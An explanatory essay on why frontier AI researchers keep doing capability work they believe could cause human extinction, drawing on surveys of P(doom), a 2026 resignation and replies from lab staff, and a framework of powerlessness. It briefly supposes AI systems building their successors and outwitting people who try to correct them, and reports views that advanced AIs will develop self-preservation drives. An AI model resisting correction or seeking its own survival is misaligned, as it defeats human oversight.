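# Why AI researchers keep building systems they fear, and whether feeling powerless explains it

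## What is puzzling about researchers who fear the AI they build?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of the people who do this work believe that later models of the same kind could kill everyone, and many of them carry on with it. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at a race toward machines that improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend), wrote publicly that Coxon was right, while still working there himself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

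By late November, employees were also worried about models that already existed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees doubt their companies can safely release their newest internal models. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones, while others think researchers can fix the problem.

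The puzzle comes down to three statements about such a person:

1. This researcher thinks the work may cause a catastrophe.
2. This researcher is decent and sane.
3. This researcher keeps doing the work.

The puzzle involves three claims about a researcher, who is said to be decent, to fear the work, and to do it. Any two of these are easy to reconcile. Nobody is puzzled by a decent person who fears the work and has left it, or by one who does the work and sees no danger in it. When all three claims are made together, most people want to reject one.

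The three do not strictly contradict each other, though. They clash only if we also assume, as most people do without noticing, that a decent and sane person stops doing work that may cause a catastrophe. If researchers really feel powerless, that is a reason to doubt the assumption, since stopping might prevent nothing or require a greater sacrifice than decency can demand. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) came close to this explanation in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, when he imagined a later species reading the warnings of today's AI researchers. He thought it would conclude that they were gripped by a conviction that they had "no choice but to build".

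### Capability work and safety work

Companies that train the most capable AI models are usually called frontier labs. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), they spend their computing power on serving customers, developing stronger models, and making those models less likely to cause harm. The leading labs are open about their goals. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* collects their statements, including one company's declared aim of "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

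Capability work is research and engineering that aims to make models more capable. Pretraining is the clearest example. Engineers run an enormous amount of text through a network with billions of numbers, and an algorithm adjusts them until the network is good at predicting what text comes next. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, and later training turns the model into an assistant or an agent.

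The daily work is less dramatic than the stakes. Some staff look after data. Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to build a web crawler that gathers all the available data on the internet, and to test how good the data are. Sample projects in another Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, include spreading a training job over thousands of chips and comparing the efficiency of different versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Once a big run starts, staff have to keep it going. Anthropic warns applicants in *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* about hardware faults, on-call duty and, around a launch, evening and weekend work. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, managed only a little over 40 people when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him in May 2024.

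Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into its codebase. One employee had not written any code for about five months. People still choose the goals, decide which experiments get computing power and judge which results to trust.

Safety work is research that aims to make models behave as intended and to keep their harms small. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a similar definition, under which a project counts if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but argues that in practice the field's boundary lies elsewhere. Alignment research also has a different standard of proof from capability research, because it has to show what nobody can make a system do rather than what the system can do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026)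 points out that one failure in a thousand is therefore more informative than the 999 successes.

In practice the two kinds of work overlap. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the answers they rate highly. This makes models better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a long-running debate about whether RLHF "really" was safety research. The company thought it was, partly because later safety methods built on it and partly because a method that makes models more valuable gives other developers a reason to invest in safety.

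*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely language models' scores on supposed safety tests follow their general capability. It combined the scores of a few dozen models on twelve ability tests into a single capability score for each model. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5 percent average correlation among the ability tests themselves. So a lab could raise its score on this "alignment" test just by training a bigger model. The models in the study are old by now, and a benchmark is not the same as the research behind it, but the finding is a good reason not to read much into a job title. Someone on a safety team may be making models more capable. It is at least as easy to mistake capability work for safety work. Anthropic describes the pretraining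 job as a contribution to "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems", though most of the sample projects concern speed, scale and reliability.

The most puzzling cases are people who do capability work and fear where it leads. Hubinger's case is less puzzling because his job is to reduce the danger, although his employer also builds the models.

### What they fear

Most of them fear a catastrophe that begins when AI systems design and train their own successors, each generation more capable than the last, until people can no longer understand or control the result. If such a system pursued aims nobody intended, it could outwit people who tried to correct it, as a chess grandmaster outplays a novice who can't tell which moves are bad. Humanity might then die out, or survive with no say in its own future.

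An extinction risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Researchers often call it P(doom). *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such estimates with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Hubinger's 10 percent is ten thousand times that, over a much shorter period, and the risk is to all of humanity. The comparison is a fair measure of how much risk other engineers tolerate, but the two numbers are less comparable because the bridge figure is based on long experience with bridges, while an extinction risk estimate is a guess.

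### Ways to dissolve the puzzle

Perhaps the researchers feel little or no fear. A lab employs many people who have never given an extinction risk estimate, and a few alarming posts do not represent their views. Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are advertising, meant to make the products "seem all-powerful" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Coxon denied that his own warnings were a marketing stunt, and advertising is a strange explanation for a resignation, though it may explain some statements by executives.

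People can also assert a danger without feeling it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* borrows the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to describe someone who says that AI will probably end the world but shows no grief, horror or urge to do anything about it. It acknowledges that this is guessing at other people's states of mind. It was also written by campaigners who think the danger is greater than the labs admit, so calm is bound to look odd to them. Calm is weak evidence in any case, because people get used to living near volcanoes and still believe in eruptions.

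Researchers can also sincerely fear AI and still think its potential benefits outweigh the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent, but stressed the 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. Someone who expects cures and abundance if it does may think the risk is worth taking, whether or not it is right to take it on everyone else's behalf.

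The researcher's decency is harder to dispute, but decent people have mixed motives. *Making Sense of the Death Race* mentions large salaries, interesting machines and the respect of important people, but warns against relying too heavily on such explanations. Wanting these things isn't wicked, but it gives people a reason to find arguments for staying more convincing than they are. Some researchers, very few as far as anyone can tell, do not think human extinction would be so bad, so it isn't puzzling that they build AI.

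The researcher may think the work itself is harmless or even helpful. An engineer who cuts the cost of a training run by 2 percent may not see how that could bring the end of the world any closer. Another may think that more capable models are safer. Nolan writes that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that stronger models follow their users' intentions better most of the time, while conceding that the lapses can do more damage. Anthropic has long held that the most serious dangers may appear only in models near human level, and that anyone who wants to study those dangers therefore needs such a model. If that is right, safety work requires some capability work, though how much it requires and whether the gain in safety outweighs the added danger are separate questions.

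### Three senses of powerlessness

Coxon paraphrased his former colleagues' reason for keeping their heads down as "It's happening anyway." The phrase can cover quite different beliefs, as three invented people illustrate.

Hanna tunes training algorithms in a team of sixty. She has savings and two offers from firms outside AI, and she thinks governments could halt large training runs within a year if they wanted to. But she thinks her resignation would delay the next model by a week at most. This is the belief in no individual effect, which holds that one's own refusal or departure would not change what gets built.

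Anil is the only person who fully understands one part of the training system, and he suspects that his leaving would delay the next model by months. But his employer sponsors his visa, he has a baby on the way, and most of his wealth is in shares he cannot yet sell. He therefore has influence but lacks the freedom to object.

Ruth runs research at a frontier lab. She is rich, and she could delay the next model with an email. She does not send it because she believes superintelligence is inevitable. She thinks the chips and the know-how have spread so widely that no company, government or treaty can now prevent it.

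All three might say that they have no choice, but they would need different remedies. Hanna might act if enough colleagues acted with her. Anil needs money, a different visa or legal protection. Neither remedy would help Ruth, who would need evidence that a halt could last. Their excuses also differ in strength. Most people would forgive Anil for much of what he does. Hanna's and Ruth's excuses depend on whether their beliefs are true, and even a false belief can keep someone working.

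### Four tests

Researchers' actions are better evidence of why they stay than the reasons they give. It is comforting to believe that leaving a job one enjoys would be pointless, and that belief may result from the decision to stay. If powerlessness explains their behaviour, four things should follow.

If lack of power keeps frightened people building AI, frightened executives should hold back more often than frightened engineers, since a chief executive, unlike an engineer, can put off a training run. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has written that more senior employees are more worried. If so, the comparison favours the explanation, since executives would have more fear as well as more power. But the comparison is harder to interpret because companies presumably promote few people who want to stop the product, and because an executive who shares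 Ruth's belief feels as helpless as a trainee.

People should also act once joint action becomes possible. Hanna's reason for staying disappears when two hundred colleagues offer to walk out with her. If she then finds another reason to stay, the first one had little to do with why she stayed. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job, so a signature is weaker evidence than a resignation.

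Researchers who quit help test this explanation. If they had stayed because they believed quitting would make no difference, that belief should have changed before they left. They should have come to think that leaving would slow the work, warn the public or lead others to leave too. Someone who resigns just to have no part in the work, still convinced that resigning will change nothing, counts against the explanation. When people in Anil's position leave, we should look for a change in their circumstances, such as getting a residence permit or becoming able to sell their shares.

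Last, if powerlessness explains why researchers stay, rival motives should add little. Once we know how powerless a researcher feels, we should predict whether she stays hardly any better by also learning what she earns, how much she likes the problems and her colleagues, what good she expects from AI, whether she hopes to steer her company from inside, or how much she fears a less careful competitor. Ideally, someone would put all these questions to the staff of several labs and check a year later who had left. The explanation itself has a difficulty, however, because having no freedom to object is a reason to stay, while having no individual effect only removes one reason to leave. Hanna's departure would change nothing, yet she could still accept one of her two offers, so something must be drawing her to this job in particular. Powerlessness explains most of what is odd about her staying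 if the ordinary pull of any good job is enough to keep her, but a good deal less if it takes unusual pay or a belief that she is helping to save the world.

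## How worried are the people who build frontier AI?

Feeling powerless can explain why people stay at the frontier labs only if those people are frightened, so it matters how many of them are. In surveys of AI researchers, the share who are worried ranges from about 3 percent to about half, depending mostly on the question asked. Nearly all of these surveys cover the whole field, and most people in the field have never worked at a frontier lab.

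### The probability researchers give

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It contacts people who have recently published in leading AI venues, mostly conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two of these surveys. The summer 2022 survey had 738 participants, 17 percent of those contacted. The October 2023 survey covered a wider range of venues and had 2,778 participants, 15 percent of those contacted.

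In both years, respondents had to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 percent both times. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent.

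Nearly everyone in AI Impacts' 2023 survey also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The simplest asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who got this version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers, so on its own it makes the typical researcher seem far more worried than the survey found.

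Another version asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its answers should have been lower than those to the broader question, because people could also use an obedient system to end humanity on purpose. Instead the median was higher, at 10 percent, perhaps because the mention of lost control made the disaster easier to imagine. The last version set a time limit of 100 years, and its median was 5 percent, the same as for the broader question with no limit. Depending on the wording, 41 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

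Wording can distort estimates far more than that. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers work with numbers all day, so their estimates may vary less. Still, the surveys aren't precise enough to separate a true 5 percent from a true 10 percent. They do show that a great many researchers, when asked, don't call the risk negligible.

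Worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts responds in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that it paid people to respond, and that 95 percent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Its best evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5 percent. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried. This settles the question for the median, but less clearly for the share who answered 10 percent or above, because people who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9 percent. Thinking about it may have made them worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

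It is also unclear which outcomes the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that some of them wrote about disasters other than extinction, so part of the 5 percent may reflect a future in which people are alive but powerless. The distinction hardly matters for the puzzle, since most people would not want to help bring about either outcome.

### Since 2023

These answers are three years old, and opinion on some related questions was changing quickly even then. In the fourteen months between the two surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at everything moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016. So researchers can come to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it, at least on average.

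AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon". The evidence that has appeared since is more limited. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events, hosts the question *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* The person who set the question polled 21 people at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, and got a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.7 percent. With so few people, two or three different answers could have shifted either figure noticeably.

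Other groups give much higher estimates, largely because of who is in them. Three-quarters of the forecasters in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Epoch AI compares the forecasters to the kind of junior AI professionals common in the AI safety community. Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the median answer was about 50 percent before the talk began. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction are not representative of other people. The same caution applies to lab employees who choose to speak to journalists.

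*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) suggests that researchers have become more inclined to slow AI development. It reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most hopeful for humanity, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 39 percent a faster one and the rest the current one. The size of the change is uncertain because the two questions differ and the groups surveyed may differ too. Support for slowing down is also not an estimate of extinction risk, since a researcher might want it for the sake of people's jobs.

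### What worries them most

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam read and labelled the answers, 3,718 in the final count, and reports the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent of answers, well outside the top ten, and the figure was about the same in industry and academia.

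The 3.4 percent covers only one of five related labels. Another 4.0 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0 percent advanced AI, 1.6 percent unspecified fears about safety and 1.0 percent the loss of human agency. The five add up to 12 percent, but the share of answers with at least one of these labels is probably lower because many answers carried more than one. The respondents may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the response rate at 4 percent and notes that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms.

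Better sampling would probably not close the gap between 3 percent and 40 or 50 percent, because the two questions measure different things. Suppose a researcher is almost certain that deepfakes will damage elections and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Asked what worries her most, she might well write "misinformation", because it is already happening and she can picture it. She would then be among both the 97 percent who did not mention existential risk and the large group who put it at 10 percent or more. Karanam's data support her conclusion that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalypse, but not the stronger claim that most think it unlikely enough to ignore.

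The 2023 AI Impacts survey found both serious worry about AI and skepticism about such worry. When 1,345 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86 percent thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. More than half of those asked about other people's fears of future AI attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Evidently, a researcher can think the public's fears are confused and still estimate a risk that would be unacceptable in commercial aviation.

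An open question misses beliefs that people hold but seldom think about, while a request for a probability can produce a number from someone who had no opinion a minute earlier. Only about one respondent in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The puzzle applies only to people who believe in the danger and have it in mind enough for it to count as a reason. Their share therefore lies somewhere between the share who name extinction first and the share who give it a high probability.

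### Industry is not the same as a frontier lab

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia had the same median answer, 5 percent, on the extinction questions. But industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, so the survey underrepresents the people most relevant here.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a larger difference. Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors at one leading conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements, with the average score in each group, were:

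| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

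People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated. They were also the least likely to think safety work wastes time, which does not fit the idea that they are reckless. Field sees two camps among the experts. One thinks of AI as a tool people can control, and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. The first camp knew less about alignment research. In the whole sample, 63 percent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Not knowing about alignment research may keep people calm, but people who are already calm may also see no reason to read it.

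Only about eighteen respondents worked in industry and about ten in safety, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is wide enough that it is probably real, but the one between industry and academia could easily be due to chance.

"Industry" is also a poor proxy for frontier labs, because it includes engineers who tune recommendations for online shops as well as those who train the next Claude, and there are far more jobs of the first kind. Nobody seems to have published a poll asking a representative sample of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta to estimate extinction risk. The evidence about their views consists of interviews, public statements and guesses.

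### Inside the labs

The largest set of interviews dates from early 2024. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, which spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of all four of those labs. One employee thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain a human-level system, although the lab expected to have one fairly soon. Many technical staff privately considered security too weak to stop a determined attacker from stealing the models. Many of those who raised concerns were weighing whether to go public, and feared they would lose their say in later decisions if they did.

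The interviews show that several labs already had worried staff nearly three years ago, and that some of them were keeping quiet. We can't tell from the interviews how many were worried, because Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, called the project a "clearing house" for the concerns of frontier researchers, and employees without concerns had no reason to take part. A person can also complain about poor security and weak containment without expecting anyone to die.

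Since then, more employees have given estimates of the danger under their own names, including Hubinger and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

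A researcher at OpenAI gave a very different account in an online discussion of how AI companies come to act against their employees' wishes. He guessed that most of his colleagues do not take the danger of extinction seriously. Another participant found this insane, given that the heads of the labs keep warning of it in public. The researcher replied that it was normal, because for most people a job is just a job, and they care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. He said nobody expects the average Amazon employee to have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

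The comparison with drones is weaker than it looks, because a delivery drone will not kill the engineer's children. But people can go without forming a firm view even of things that affect them enormously. The guess also fits the surveys better than it first appears to, because an engineer who never thinks about extinction might still write "5 percent" on a questionnaire, and a colleague would be right to say that she does not take the risk seriously.

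Neither Coxon nor the OpenAI researcher has counted how many people are worried. Coxon had just resigned over the danger, and people who care about a subject tend to spend time with others who do. The OpenAI researcher could see only part of a company that, by his account, had roughly doubled every year since he arrived. He also made his guess before the alarm that Mills reported in November 2026.

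### Do the senior people worry more?

Marks, the Anthropic team leader, has written that concern rises with seniority. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Harris told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely, who are often the most knowledgeable, tend to be the most concerned.

Worry can rise with seniority even if most staff are unconcerned. Suppose a lab has 100 senior and 900 junior researchers, and 60 percent of the senior ones and 15 percent of the junior ones are seriously worried. About four in five researchers at the lab are then not seriously worried. A visitor who met only the leadership would come away with Coxon's impression, while one who met staff of all ranks would agree with the OpenAI researcher.

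If senior staff do express more fear than junior staff, what an outsider should conclude depends on the cause. Senior people see unreleased models and internal test results, so their fear may rest on better information. They may also have joined earlier, when recruits may have come because they already took the danger seriously. When a company doubles in size every year, at least half of its staff have been there for less than twelve months, so the average view could change because of who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. This is called a selection effect. A third possibility is that senior people are no more afraid than their juniors but feel freer to say so.

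Outside the labs, seniority makes little difference. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58 percent of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of researchers with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those with twenty years or more in their field. This is some evidence against the idea that experience in AI research by itself makes people fearful. It is little help in judging the effect of experience with frontier models, because a professor with twenty years in computer vision may have none.

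An anonymous poll of a random sample of staff at several labs would settle most of this. It should begin with the open question about what worries people most, then ask for a probability in the wording AI Impacts uses, so that researchers could compare the answers with those of the wider field. They would also need each person's rank, year of arrival and type of work. If people who joined in the same year worry more the higher they have risen, early arrival can't be the whole explanation. If the same people grow more worried after they gain access to unreleased models, information is probably the cause. The labs could run such a poll in a week, though they might be reluctant to publish the results.

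### How many people the puzzle concerns

Without such a poll, only a rough range is possible, and it depends on where one draws the line. It is reasonable to count researchers as worried if they put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 percent or more, because few people would knowingly accept that risk for the sake of an ordinary job. A threshold of 5 percent would include many more researchers. By the standards of bridge engineers, almost any researcher who gives a figure above zero would count.

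If a lab's 1,000 researchers and engineers resembled the AI Impacts respondents of 2023, between 380 and 510 would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Some of these do safety work, so it is less puzzling that they stay. If 50 to 100 do, that leaves roughly 300 to 450 people who do capability work and would admit, if asked, to a belief that seems to make that work wrong. But the London survey suggests that only 34 to 120 people would bring up the danger unprompted. Safety staff would make up a good part of that group, leaving perhaps 50 people at most who do capability work.

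So the puzzle applies to roughly 5 to 45 percent of the technical workforce. The true figure could lie outside that range, since frontier staff may be more or less worried than other researchers. They know more about the newest models, but the most frightened people may refuse to join a lab or may soon leave. The OpenAI researcher's guess makes the top of the range less likely, and the number of employees now voicing alarm makes the bottom less likely too. A reasonable single guess is about one in five, or some 200 people in a lab of that size.

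## What do researchers mean when they say they cannot stop it?

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered some of the ideas behind tools such as ChatGPT, quit Google and began warning people about AI. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work because he could not see how to keep bad actors from misusing it. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023).

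This is the replacement argument: "If I did not do this job, someone else would do it." It assumes that one person's refusal would make no difference. Hinton said only that his own refusal would not have halted the research, not that he could not afford to refuse or that no government could have halted it. He also called this an excuse, a word people rarely use for a reason they find fully convincing.

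Hinton used to give a different reason for working on a dangerous technology. McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports that when people asked, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, and say that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. By 2023 he had stopped saying that. Both reasons may have been true all along, but the earlier one is about curiosity, which doesn't depend on believing that someone else would do the work if he didn't.

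A month before Hinton's interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that many researchers working on these systems expected a catastrophe, and that more of them would say so in private than in public. He said they thought others would go on even if they quit, so they might as well keep going. Yudkowsky called this a collective action problem, meaning that people who would all prefer to stop together have no reason to stop alone. He wanted the rest of humanity to impose an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs.

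Yudkowsky did not name these researchers or say how many he meant, so in 2023 outsiders mostly had to take his word for it. But in July 2026, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Two months later, a resignation prompted several of them to say publicly what they feared, and one to explain why the work continued.

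### The exchange of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, work that directly advances AI capabilities. On September 8 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry altogether, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares would have begun to vest.

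Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. He said OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reproduces the rest of the post, in which Coxon says that Anthropic's staff don't trust any other developer to be careful, and therefore feel they have to build the technology themselves even though it is dangerous.

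Neither explanation is about helpless individuals. Coxon describes a shortage of fear at OpenAI, which matches the OpenAI researcher's guess about his colleagues. At Anthropic, he describes the race argument: "If our company stopped, a less careful developer would get there first." People who believe this think their company's choices matter a great deal.

Powerlessness comes up only when Coxon addresses his former colleagues. According to Fortune (2026), he urged lab researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like. He asked whether they wanted to start a reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error, on a superintelligence whose mind they did not rigorously understand. He also asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions.

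Coxon asked researchers to speak up rather than keep quiet, which is easier than resigning, though Nolan reads this as a call to follow his lead. A researcher who is sure that her departure would delay nothing could still stay in her job and add her name to a demand. To answer Coxon, she would also have to believe that demands are useless, even when hundreds of people make them. Coxon plainly did not believe that. He wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which he would be unlikely to propose if he thought nobody could stop the technology.

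He also seems to have expected his resignation to have some effect. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. That is not sinister, but people who think leaving is futile do not usually arrange for a newspaper to cover it. His case therefore fits the idea that people leave once they think leaving will achieve something. It would take a record of his thinking at the time to show whether he had thought leaving was futile during the three years he stayed.

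Coxon's posts are limited evidence of other people's motives. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, told Fortune that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company and that his case was about broad ideas. Coxon also had rather little time to learn why his colleagues stay, though enough to hear them say they are afraid. He had been at Anthropic for at most four months, according to paddo, or six weeks, according to critics.

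Two people who knew the company better soon replied. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, told readers that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes the rest of his post, in which he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That is a bleak assessment of his own employer, but it is not a statement of powerlessness, and a person could write the same words as a reason to work harder.

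Writing in a personal capacity, Samuel Marks said that AI developers continue despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He did not mention personal helplessness.

Marks is a senior insider, but his account is not strong evidence against the powerlessness explanation, because by "AI developers" he mostly seems to mean companies. When he writes about the people who work there, he calls them "AI developer staff" and says that many of them "desperately want to slow down" so that they can work out how to build AI more safely. He therefore explains why Anthropic and its rivals keep training models, but not why an engineer who wants to slow down still comes to work. That engineer may well feel powerless if her employer isn't slowing down. But the same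 staff signed the July letter, so they can't have been convinced that asking was pointless.

Marks also said that he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely. That is nearly the opposite of believing that one person's choice has no effect, and Hubinger's job suggests a similar hope. So the people who answered Coxon most fully were not the ones whose decision to stay is most puzzling. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, also called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But nobody who still did Coxon's old job and shared his fears replied to explain why they stayed.

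The nearest thing came from company leaders. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the time called for extreme caution. Nolan reports that Pachocki had written a few days earlier that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky, and that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. OpenAI had meanwhile begun training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting the training of models.

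The Next Web concluded that everyone involved is in a trap. They all seem to believe in the danger, and none of them believes they can stop alone, because that would give the lead to whoever worries least. This is a fair reconstruction of the race argument, but "can" has two meanings here. Anthropic's leaders can cancel a training run, in that the staff would obey and the chips would go idle. They believe, however, that cancelling it would make matters worse. Someone in that position has made a choice, perhaps a correct one, so "we cannot stop" is misleading.

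The replacement argument is also in tension with the race argument, since who does the work makes no difference under the first and an enormous difference under the second. An engineer can consistently hold both if she thinks that engineers are interchangeable but companies are not. But if she uses the race to justify her work, she should admit that she is helping her company win, because the race gives her no reason to work if her labour adds nothing.

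### Nobody can stop it, or nobody will

*Making Sense of the Death Race* gives a fuller version of the reasoning Yudkowsky described in 2023. He and Nate Soares imagine an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger. If she does not work there, OpenAI probably destroys the world anyway, and if OpenAI shut down, Google would do it instead. If she does work there, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary and may gain some power and fame, provided she survives.

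Her reasoning has two steps, one about a single person and one about a single company. Neither shows that AI development is inevitable, since a law that bound both OpenAI and Google might stop them. So a researcher can accept her whole argument and still strongly support a ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument is part of the story but overdone, and that it does not explain most of what happens at the labs. They give more weight to people getting used to extreme risks, falling for hopeful ideas, and never quite feeling what they say they believe. Yudkowsky had earlier written in TIME that researchers kept going because they believed others would. The later account gives powerlessness a smaller role. Both men have argued with lab founders and staff for many years, but they have no survey to support their explanation, and much of it is a guess, as they acknowledge.

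Their clearest real example is Elon Musk. He had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 he said he had dragged his feet on it for years before realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could be either a spectator or a participant, and preferred to participate. He added that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

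Musk is about as free to object as anyone, so neither money nor a visa can have stopped him from doing so. His belief that AI would arrive regardless removed an objection to taking part, but he also had to want to take part.

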